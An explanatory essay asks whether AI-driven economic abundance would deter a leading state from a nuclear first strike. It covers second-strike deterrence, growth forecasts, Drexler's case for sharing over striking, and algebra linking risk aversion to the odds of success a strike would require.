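# Would AI-driven abundance make a nuclear first strike a bad bet?

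## First strikes, retaliation and the wealth AI might bring

A nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It has made little sense against a large nuclear power for decades, because the victim could retaliate with the weapons that survived. Advanced AI might help a state find and destroy weapons that are now safe, but it might also make every state so rich that it would have little to gain from doing so.

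Suppose the United States is several years ahead of China in AI. Military advisers tell the president that a strike would probably leave China with no usable nuclear weapons. Economic advisers say that AI and robots will make the world economy a hundred times larger within a few decades, and that China would settle for a minority share. The president can strike and gamble on dominance, or accept most of a much larger economy. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on AI strategy, argues that with that much wealth available, sharing it would be better than striking. Other writers think dominance would still be tempting, or worry more about what China might do while the president was deciding.

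### Why retaliation deters

Deterring a state means persuading it that it would lose more than it could gain from an action. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, explained nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Such deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. While both sides have it, Lalwani said, "a first strike would be suicidal".

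The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would survive. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia and China move some of theirs around on large trucks, and Britain keeps all its weapons on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined Lalwani in the interview, said that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker that misses even one submarine has probably not won in any meaningful sense.

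The threat of nuclear retaliation also limits what rich countries can do to poorer ones. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russia would risk nuclear war over. An AI boom would not change that by itself. The state ahead in AI could have a hundred times the output of a nuclear-armed rival and still have to respect that rival's vital interests. It could escape that limit only by neutralizing the rival's nuclear weapons, which creates the temptation to strike.

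An attacker can counter a second strike in three ways. It can destroy the weapons, which requires finding every silo, truck and submarine. It can cut the command and communication networks that carry the order to fire, or it can shoot down the missiles the victim launches. A splendid first strike leaves the rival unable to retaliate at all. Strategists use the term "damage limitation" for the lesser aim of reducing the harm from retaliation without wholly preventing it.

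Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so a president would have to act on an estimate. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine an AI system that located all of China's nuclear weapons with "100% certainty". The president might still doubt that the system was foolproof.

### Winning, and winning cheaply

Writers on AI strategy use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the usual story of how a state might get one. A small lead in AI widens quickly once one side automates AI research, because better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. The leader turns that lead into an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one.

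How quickly the lead would widen depends on the returns to research effort, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls r. Automation adds research labour, which speeds progress, but each further advance is harder to find. When r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace holds steady. Above 1, each round of progress supplies enough extra research labour to make the next round faster. Using historical data, Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. By then, a laggard still one year behind on the calendar would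 be several years behind as measured at today's pace.

Another obstacle may well arise, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The laggard might also keep up by copying the leader's methods or stealing its models. Delaney points out that a large lead would then never develop.

Delaney also distinguishes between two kinds of advantage, and the difference matters a good deal for the president's choice. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary, but it may suffer large losses in the process. A state with an "overwhelming strategic advantage" can get what it wants with negligible losses. The United States might be sure to prevail over China and still lose a great deal by pulling resources out of its own explosive growth and forgoing trade with a rich partner. If some Chinese weapons survived, it might also lose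 cities.

The president in the example has neither a decisive nor an overwhelming advantage, since a strike that would *probably* work doesn't meet even Delaney's strict definition of a decisive one. A leader with an overwhelming advantage would face no gamble, so its restraint would have to come from its values or from the benefits of trade. The argument from abundance matters most when the leader's advantage is less than overwhelming, and it could plausibly win but might also suffer terribly for trying.

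### How much wealth

Abundance here means a very large increase in total output, such as a hundredfold or a thousandfold, caused by AI and automation. Ordinary growth is much slower. The world economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 per cent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3 per cent a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years and takes more than 150 years to grow a hundredfold.

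The boldest published scenario comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have shaped how people at the leading AI companies picture the future. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview, he imagines AI that can do whatever the most productive people can do, joined to robots that can build more robots. Growth would then depend on how fast the machine economy could copy its own parts, which might take a few months or less. Countries that stayed out would face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large. Shulman argues that physical limits leave room for this growth. Humanity uses about 10<sup>13</sup> watts, while the Earth receives about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight. Capturing a twentieth of that sunlight would supply roughly a thousand times today's consumption. Waste heat would limit growth on Earth beyond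 that point, so industry would have to move into space.

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), cites a less extreme figure. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, world productivity doubles in three years if human-level general AI needs a training run no more than 2,500 times larger than the largest so far.

Most economists expect much less growth than "abundance" implies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that took years takes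 months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. In that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, published under the same title, adds that economists gave the scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, and that it would leave the American economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger than their main forecast. That is a large gain, but it is unlikely to change a president's nuclear strategy.

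The gap between these views is easiest to see as waiting time. The table assumes that each rate holds steady, which is a simplification.

| Growth path | Time to double | Time to grow hundredfold | Time to grow thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World forecast for 2026, 3.1% a year | 23 years | 151 years | 226 years |
| Economists' forecast for the US with rapid AI progress, 3.5% a year | 20 years | 134 years | 201 years |
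| Doubling every three years | 3 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 7 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every three months | 3 months | 20 months | 2½ years |

Some estimates reviewed by Karger and colleagues are lower still. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Such estimates depend heavily on how good the AI is. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer experiments, in which each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task takes by 8 per cent. It estimates a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over ten years, not counting any speeding up of research.

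One explanation for why informed people differ by a factor of a thousand, given in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), is that AI researchers expect human-level general AI and most economists don't. The survey by Karger and colleagues counts against this. Its rapid scenario asked economists to assume something very close to general AI, and they still forecast growth that America has seen before. The survey found that the disagreement is mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon such AI will arrive.

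The main sceptical theory is about weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that improve slowest therefore limit how fast the economy grows. For example, a builder with free engineering drawings may still have to wait for a permit before building a bridge. In another 2026 model covered by the same review, growth can still explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

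Much depends on how many weak links would remain. If robots can do nearly all physical work, the remaining ones are mostly human choices, such as regulation and slow adoption, which survey respondents were told to take into account. These could hold growth down for a long time. But in the rapid scenario, machines would have outperformed people at most tasks for twenty years by 2050, and growth of 3.5 per cent looks low for such a world. Delay on that scale would postpone abundance without ruling it out, but a leader deciding whether to strike may give little weight to wealth that is sixty years away.

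### What AI has done to growth so far

By late 2026 AI had visibly raised investment but not yet the long-run rate of growth. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The first official estimate had been 3.4 per cent, close to the average of 3.1 per cent since 1947. Discussing that estimate in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton wrote that AI investment was booming, but that its net contribution to American output was more modest because much of the money went on imported equipment. The big change from the previous quarter came from businesses adding to their inventories.

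Productivity is the better test, since abundance requires far more output from each hour of human work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows output per hour rising at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, however. Productivity rose 2.4 per cent over the full year, and since late 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

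None of this rules out the large scenarios. The same staff paper describes large and lasting effects on productivity as likely. It also notes that AI already appears to be speeding up research, citing the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests why the statistics would lag. Computers have so far done only a small portion of the economy's tasks, so doubling the world's computing power has brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. As AI takes over more kinds of work, he expects each doubling of computing power to bring at least a full doubling of revenue. If he is right, growth figures would look ordinary until rather late, and a leader might have to choose between striking and sharing while the wealth was still a forecast.

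### Two different decisions

While the president decides whether to use the country's lead to disarm China, China also has to decide whether to attack while it still has the means to do damage.

Pruet and colleagues consider a simple scenario in which one nation leads in AI and another is permanently behind. The leader can either race ahead or sign an agreement that preserves rough parity. The laggard can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the laggard has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI abruptly brings decisive advantage, waiting might be worse for the laggard than a war, and an early attack starts to look reasonable. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, since AI is worth having even for a country with no enemies.

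The leader's attack would be a first strike in the strict sense, aimed at nuclear forces, while the laggard would more likely target data centres and power supplies. Delaney lists options for the laggard ranging from cyberattacks, sabotage and conventional missiles to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country. Such an attack would succeed if it slowed the leader down, even without disarming it.

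Abundance gives the leader more to lose from a failed strike and a good life without one. The laggard might receive some of the leader's new wealth, but that growing economy could also one day let the leader overpower it. A promised share is worth waiting for only if the laggard expects the leader to keep sharing once nothing compels it to. Political scientists call the difficulty of making such a promise credible a commitment problem.

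## The case that abundance favours sharing over striking

A laggard's doubts about a promised share matter only if the leader wants to share in the first place, and a leader that thinks it could win everything may not. Drexler argues that it should want to, because the extra wealth it could seize would be worth little compared with what it would put at risk. His argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will expand the world's resources enormously.
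2. The more a state already has, the less each further unit of resources is worth to it.
3. A fair share of the expanded total would therefore give a state nearly all the benefit that wealth can bring.
4. Trying to seize the rest would risk a war in which the state could lose everything.
5. The state therefore does better by sharing.

### Dividing a much larger total

Drexler gave an early version of the argument in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He was looking for futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present, and called them "Paretotopian". Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

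In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler compares 50 per cent growth with thousandfold growth. For two states that start with equal resources, the table shows what each would end up with, as a multiple of what it has now.

| Division of the total | After 50% growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1.5 times for each | 1,000 times for each |
| One state takes 90% of the total | 2.7 times, and 0.3 times for the other | 1,800 times, and 200 times for the other |
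| One state takes all the growth | 2 times, and no change for the other | 1,999 times, and no change for the other |

If two equally wealthy states grow by 50 per cent and one takes 90 per cent of the total, the other is left with less than a third of what it started with, so it has good reason to fight. After thousandfold growth, the same split makes the smaller party 200 times richer than it is today. The larger party gets 1,800 times its present wealth, compared with the 1,000 times it could have had from an even split without a quarrel.

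Drexler values these outcomes using logarithmic utility, which treats every doubling of wealth as equally valuable, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A thousandfold increase in wealth is then worth almost ten doublings, and going from 1,000 to 1,800 times the starting wealth adds less than one more.

On a logarithmic scale, however, taking a larger share is just as rewarding when the total is larger. Moving from half the total to 90 per cent multiplies a state's wealth by 1.8 whatever the total, so it is worth 0.85 of a doubling in both of Drexler's cases. With 50 per cent growth, an even split is worth only 0.58 of a doubling, so a state gains more from the larger share than from growth. With thousandfold growth, an even split is worth about ten doublings. The larger share then adds less than a tenth as much as growth does, and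 a state that goes to war over shares puts the much larger gain from growth at risk.

Drexler thinks most people would care even less about extra resources than logarithmic utility implies. He asks readers to imagine living on $100,000 a year. Most people would be excited by the chance to double that. Going from $100 million to $200 million is also a doubling, but few people on $100,000 would care much which of the two they got. Some preferences are also satiable, meaning that a finite amount of resources can almost fully meet them.

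This argument assumes that the state makes one big decision while it is still comparatively poor. Drexler acknowledges this and says that a series of small decisions would be different. In an economy that doubles every year, a leader who looked only one year ahead could gain one doubling from growth and almost as much, 0.85 of a doubling, from taking a bigger share. A country that had grown used to being a hundred times richer might also start to care about the next doubling.

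The leader also has to believe the forecast. If AI progresses rapidly, economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect a growth rate that would only slightly more than double the American economy by 2050. That is much closer to Drexler's 50 per cent case, in which he finds a strong incentive for greed.

Risk makes sharing look better still. The research organisation Forethought gives an example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would be left with 1. Or they could agree to take 5,000 each. The average result is practically the same either way, but with logarithmic utility, going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore worth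 no more than a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal offers.

In Forethought's example, the loser of a race keeps a tenth of what it has now. A state that launched a nuclear strike and failed could end up with much less. But the benefit of a deal is greatest when the odds are even, and it almost disappears once one side is nearly certain to win. A state far enough ahead to consider disarming its rival may therefore gain less from a deal than it would have a few years earlier.

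### Wants that growth can't meet

Drexler concedes that people want things besides resources. They value positional goods for the rank they confer, and growth can't raise everyone's rank. He thinks growth would soften this competition because people at the bottom would still live well. In the 2018 talk he seriously suggested that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the world's poor had orbital spacecraft.

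Someone who values power over others can get more of it only if the others have less. Drexler calls this "problematic" but proposes no remedy. Many states also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Territory is another difficulty, because an economy can grow a thousandfold without making a disputed island any larger. Drexler believes competition for resources underlies many religious and ethnic conflicts, but he expects its effects to persist even if the competition ends.

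These are large concessions in an argument about a nuclear strike. Few people imagine an American president attacking China to get more goods. Fear of China, or a wish to dominate it, is a more likely motive, and abundance does much less to reduce either.

### Drexler's payoff table

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) quantifies a choice facing two great powers. Each can seek cooperation, meaning an arrangement that keeps both secure, or domination, meaning offensive superiority. Drexler argues that a state that only wants to deter its rival ends up seeking domination, because nobody knows how much strength deterrence requires.

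| | B seeks cooperation | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks cooperation** | 95 for each | A loses 100, B gains 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | A gains 100, B loses 100 | ±100? for each |

The numbers are only illustrative, and they rest on several assumptions. The small gap between 95 and 100 comes from the argument about thousandfold growth and measures material welfare alone. Drexler admits that it may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. His 95 includes security as well as wealth, which assumes that cooperation has already made both sides safe. The winner's 100 assumes that the bid succeeds and deducts nothing for losses from fighting. When both sides seek domination, Drexler gives the payoff as "±100?" without estimating the odds, and that range would have to include a nuclear war that ruined both.

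The numbers as they stand don't support Drexler's claim that rational, well-informed states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. If B cooperates, A gets 100 from domination and only 95 from cooperation. If B seeks domination, A is certain to lose 100 by cooperating but has a chance of winning if it competes. A does better by seeking domination whatever B does, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which usually ends badly for both players.

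Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. They reason that racing would increase the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy, so even the winner might regret it.

Adding risk to Drexler's table has the same effect. Suppose a bid for domination against a cooperative rival might fail, and the state would lose 100 if it did. Cooperation becomes the better choice if the chance of failure is above 2.5 per cent. Few attacks on a nuclear power would have a lower chance of failure than that, so Drexler's conclusion still holds if the two states care only about wealth and security.

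Drexler blames the arms race mainly on a failure of imagination. Neither side will accept subordination, and both assume that lasting mutual security is technically impossible, so competing looks like the only realistic option. He proposes that a state that sees the alternative should press its rival to accept it, for the good of both. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he borrows from the strategist Thomas Schelling, because warnings are easier to believe and less provocative. A threat is a promise to punish, which the rival may doubt if the punishment would also hurt the state that carries it out. A warning describes what will follow anyway, such as the danger that an unrestrained arms race will destroy both countries.

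### Defensive stability

A rich country can still fear attack, and its neighbour's new wealth may make the fear worse. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 summary of these ideas, Drexler writes that abundance can "blunt incentives for existential gambles" but "doesn't address security". Vast resources are a threat only if a neighbour can use them to attack, so each side needs good reason to think that the other can't.

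Drexler's answer is defensive stability, which means that each side's defences are strong enough that neither could gain by attacking, even if one is much richer than the other. He builds on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis about the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and its neighbours may think it is preparing to attack and arm in response. Jervis found that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

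Drexler thinks advanced AI could change both conditions. Automated industry could build defensive systems in enormous numbers while an agreement stopped either side from building offensive weapons to match. Defence could then win by quantity, even if a single interceptor were no better than a single missile (*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, 2024). To check compliance, he relies on "structured transparency", which lets inspectors confirm specific facts about a weapon or a factory without learning its other secrets.

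The argument for sharing depends heavily on this idea. Without it, a leader that wanted only its fair share might still strike out of fear, and the 95 in Drexler's table would be far too high. The idea also makes a bid for domination likely to fail, so the 100 would no longer be available.

Defences on this scale are a long way off. In the March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An attacker can also add decoys, which often cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them. AI and robots would make interceptors cheaper, but also missiles and decoys. Drexler's plan therefore depends on the agreement to limit offensive weapons at least as much as on the technology.

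The transition could itself be dangerous. A state that completed an effective shield before its rival did could strike without much fear of retaliation, so the rival might treat the shield as preparation for a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union once dealt with this by limiting their defences under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which, as Forethought points out, kept both countries vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to break away. Drexler instead wants both sides to be protected, and hopes to get there through gradual, coordinated steps that each can verify.

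In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler also predicts that AI will first make software secure, then make verification practical, then expand industrial production, and only then allow overwhelming defences. For some time, states might expect great wealth and have better means of attack, but lack reliable protection. Ordinary nuclear deterrence, which he considers fragile, would have to keep the peace until the defences were ready.

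### A strike as a gamble

In the same essay, Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning an AI arms race, because AI research takes unexpected turns, some of it happens in secret, and weapons that work in tests often fail against an enemy that adapts. A state can't even be sure what its rival already knows. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Drexler concedes that one side's advantage might eventually become obvious, but thinks this could be dangerous, since the losing side might turn to nuclear weapons while it still could.

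Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar view of a first strike without assuming abundance. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a splendid first strike would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons in the belief that everything would work, which he called "a huge gamble". An attacker couldn't test its malware on the enemy's real command network, for example, because the test might look like the start of a war. It would have to use a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the best-protected systems in the world.

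Even if the malware worked, retaliation might follow. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain has been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership had been killed.

Winter-Levy also thinks leaders would worry more about a failed strike than about losing an AI race. They know what nuclear war looks like, but have little idea what it would be like to live in a world where another country had won the race, or whether it would be so bad. This guess about psychology is plausible, and it applies most directly to a state that is afraid of falling behind, since a leader who is already ahead can avoid losing without striking anyone.

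The gains from a first strike are also uncertain. An attacker that destroyed all of China's nuclear weapons might still be unable to control China. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban but failed to impose its will on either.

Nuclear strategists disagree about how effective a first strike would have to be to count as a success. Most academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that winning would mean nothing. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who took that view might accept a gamble that most scholars would call insane, and Drexler's argument would have to persuade that president too.

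### From wealth to nuclear restraint

Only some of these writers connect abundance with nuclear restraint. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler expects a share of the new wealth to become more attractive than "risking everything for dominance". He adds in a footnote that anyone whose plan depends on subduing a nuclear superpower should look for a safer plan.

Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that countries behind in AI would much rather share in the leader's "superabundance" than risk a nuclear war, if the leader could guarantee that it would share and never use the technology to trample others. But Delaney thinks such a guarantee would be very hard to give.

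In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that AI favours a foreign policy of restraint. Because they think AI's greatest effects will be economic, they want the United States to put "butter over guns", investing at home and trading for the chips and minerals it lacks. This supports a premise of the case for sharing over striking, but they don't discuss disarming a rival. They assume that nuclear deterrence keeps America safe, and would worry about Chinese AI only if China's lead grew large enough to threaten the American homeland.

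A speculative online essay, *freeing thucydides*, argues that rivals who are unsure who would win should prefer almost any negotiated settlement to a fight, and that AI could negotiate and enforce one. The argument depends on the damage war does and would hold even in a world that never got richer. It fails if each side values the other's losses for their own sake, because the destruction would then no longer count as a loss to both.

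In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a single authority that controls the whole world. He thought human organisations had several reasons to hold back. Most resources bring them diminishing returns, so a state typically won't risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of expanding tenfold. Leaders may refuse on moral grounds or settle for what seems good enough, and they find it hard to predict the results of an untried action. Conspirators also have to worry that some of them will later push the others aside.

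Bostrom's example about territory shows less than it seems to, because a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much is an exactly fair bet, which anyone at all averse to risk would turn down. A president with a 90 per cent chance of disarming China would face a much more favourable bet, and might take it despite being fairly cautious. How favourable the odds would have to be depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value as total wealth grows.

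Bostrom didn't conclude that states would hold back. He thought that conquering the world would have taken an almost unthinkable toll even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but that a large enough technological lead would reduce that toll. If a country could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged, a first strike would be "a lot more tempting".

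## How abundance changes the odds a state should accept

Presidents might disagree about whether a 90 per cent chance of disarming China is high enough to justify a first strike. The required probability of success is the lowest chance at which a strike would be worth as much to a state as the share it would get in peace. Simple algebra shows that the effect of abundance on this probability depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to a state as it grows richer, and on how much of the new wealth the state would lose if its strike failed.

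### Deriving the required probability

Let Q be total output as a multiple of today's, so Q is 1 now and 1,000 after thousandfold growth. Under a peaceful bargain, the leader receives a share s of Q. A successful strike raises that share to g. A failed strike leaves the leader with an amount d, in the same units as Q, after the victim retaliates. The function u gives the value the leader places on a given amount of resources.

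Peace is then worth u(sQ). A strike that succeeds with probability p is worth, on average, p × u(gQ) + (1 − p) × u(d). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the required probability, p*:

p* = [u(sQ) − u(d)] / [u(gQ) − u(d)]

Drexler's example uses an even split and a 90 per cent share, so s is 0.5 and g is 0.9. If retaliation would leave the leader with a tenth of today's combined output, d is 0.1. A leader that has half of that output today would then lose four-fifths of what it has.

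The last term to specify is u. Economists use a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, to describe how quickly extra wealth loses value. When γ is 0, value is linear and every extra unit is worth as much as the last. When γ is 1, value is logarithmic and every doubling is worth the same. When γ is 2, the value of an amount c is −1/c, and each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. The table shows the required probability of success in each case.

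| Total output | Linear value (γ = 0) | Logarithmic value (γ = 1) | Value of −1/c (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50% | 73.2% | 90% |
| 10 times today's | 55.1% | 86.9% | 99.1% |
| 100 times today's | 55.5% | 91.4% | 99.91% |
| 1,000 times today's | 55.6% | 93.5% | 99.991% |

Abundance barely changes the odds that a leader with linear values should accept, because such a leader has more to lose but also more to win. With logarithmic values, the highest chance of failure a leader should accept falls from 27 per cent to 6.5 per cent, and the first tenfold growth accounts for two-thirds of that drop. With γ at 2, it falls from one in ten to about one in 11,000, and no adviser could honestly promise a president those odds for an operation that nobody had rehearsed.

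### A bigger fall, or a smaller prize

The odds of success that the leader should demand equal the loss from failure divided by the gain from success, both measured from the peaceful share. With logarithmic value, success adds 0.85 of a doubling both today and after thousandfold growth, but failure subtracts 2.3 doublings today and 12.3 after that growth. The leader should therefore demand odds of about 2.7 to 1 today and 14.5 to 1 in a world a thousand times richer.

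When γ is 2, growth hardly changes how much the leader loses by failing, because being reduced to a tenth of today's output is dreadful whatever the leader might otherwise have had. But the extra 40 per cent of the total that success would bring is worth only a thousandth as much after thousandfold growth as it is today.

Drexler says that abundance weakens the incentive for greed, so his argument needs abundance to shrink the prize. In a footnote, he admits that logarithmic value doesn't have this effect, and relies instead on his example of the person living on $100,000 a year. He concludes that no fixed curve can describe such preferences across vast differences in wealth, because the value a person places on an outcome depends on their situation at the time. This is a reasonable account of personal spending, but it is less clear whether it describes a government choosing between half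 of the world's future resources and nearly all of them.

Drexler's payoff table favours cooperation once the chance of failure exceeds 2.5 per cent, so the required probability of success is 97.5 per cent. With logarithmic value and the shares used here, the economy would have to grow almost two-billionfold for the required probability to be that high. With a γ of about 1.2, thousandfold growth is enough, so Drexler's payoffs require the value of extra wealth to fall only slightly faster than it does under logarithmic value.

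### Changing the terms

A larger share in peace can raise the odds a leader should demand before striking nearly as much as growth can. If value is logarithmic and the leader expected 70 per cent of the total in peace, it should demand an 89 per cent chance of success even with no growth. With an even split and hundredfold growth, it should demand 91 per cent. A laggard that wanted to discourage a strike might therefore benefit from accepting a smaller share, provided it could tolerate the result.

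The table assumes, in the attacker's favour, that a successful strike leaves the whole of the larger economy intact, but a war might destroy part of it. If the fighting destroyed more than four-ninths of the economy, 90 per cent of what remained would be less than the half the leader would have had in peace, and the leader should not strike even if victory were certain.

A forecast of abundance does little to discourage a first strike if the leader mostly doubts it. Suppose the leader sees a one in ten chance of thousandfold growth and otherwise expects none. With logarithmic value, the leader should demand an 80 per cent chance of success before striking, compared with 73 per cent if they expected no growth and 94 per cent if they were certain of abundance. With γ at 2, the figure is 91 per cent, barely above the 90 per cent they should demand with no prospect of growth.

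The formula also leaves out the risk that peace will collapse. If a collapse would leave the leader as badly off as a failed strike, and a successful strike would remove that danger, the required probability of success falls by the same proportion as the chance of collapse. A 10 per cent chance lowers it from 94 to 84 per cent with logarithmic value, and from 99.99 to 90 per cent with γ at 2. However rich the world becomes, the required probability cannot exceed the chance that peace will last. This arithmetic underlies Drexler's insistence on defensive stability.

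*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem in the race to build general AI, where a greater risk of catastrophe doesn't stop the competitors. A state has no reason to hold back because of a danger it faces whatever it does. Retaliation is a better deterrent because it results from the state's own attack, but a leader who already expects war may no longer see it as a consequence of attacking.

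### How quickly wealth loses value

Everything in the table depends on γ, and economists who study AI have had to choose values for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction faster growth would justify. In his simplest model, a society can use an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up". His value of life has a firmer basis, since economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

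The society should keep using the AI until further growth is no longer worth the risk. With logarithmic value, that means running it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk. With γ at 3, it should stop even sooner, when it is 27 per cent richer and has run a risk of about 2 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, it should not use the AI in any of these cases.

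The results differ so much because value has a ceiling whenever γ is greater than 1. Even infinite consumption can only bring people up to that ceiling, and Americans are already fairly close to it in Jones's model. He tests this with a one-off risk of extinction. A society with γ at 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and up to 7.1 per cent for immediate infinite consumption. With exactly logarithmic value, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which Jones calls "unappealing".

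In Jones's problem, wealth is the reward for taking the risk. A leader in a nuclear standoff can have most of the wealth without striking, so a high γ is a reason to use AI cautiously in his problem and to leave the rival's weapons alone in this one. Jones also finds that if AI halved the death rate as well, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a society with γ at 2 should accept a 29 per cent risk of extinction to get 10 per cent growth. But a leader who expected the same medical advances in peacetime would risk those extra years by striking first.

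*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) connects wealth with caution more directly. In its model, new technology makes people richer but also raises the risk of catastrophe, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and need all their consumption. As they grow richer, consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk eventually starts to fall. If γ is greater than 1, the risk falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving indefinitely; otherwise, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

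Their simulation sets γ at 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomic research, and the present risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has roughly a 65 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Both versions support the idea that rich societies will spend more to avoid disaster. But the model has a single planner, who has no rival to fear or disarm.

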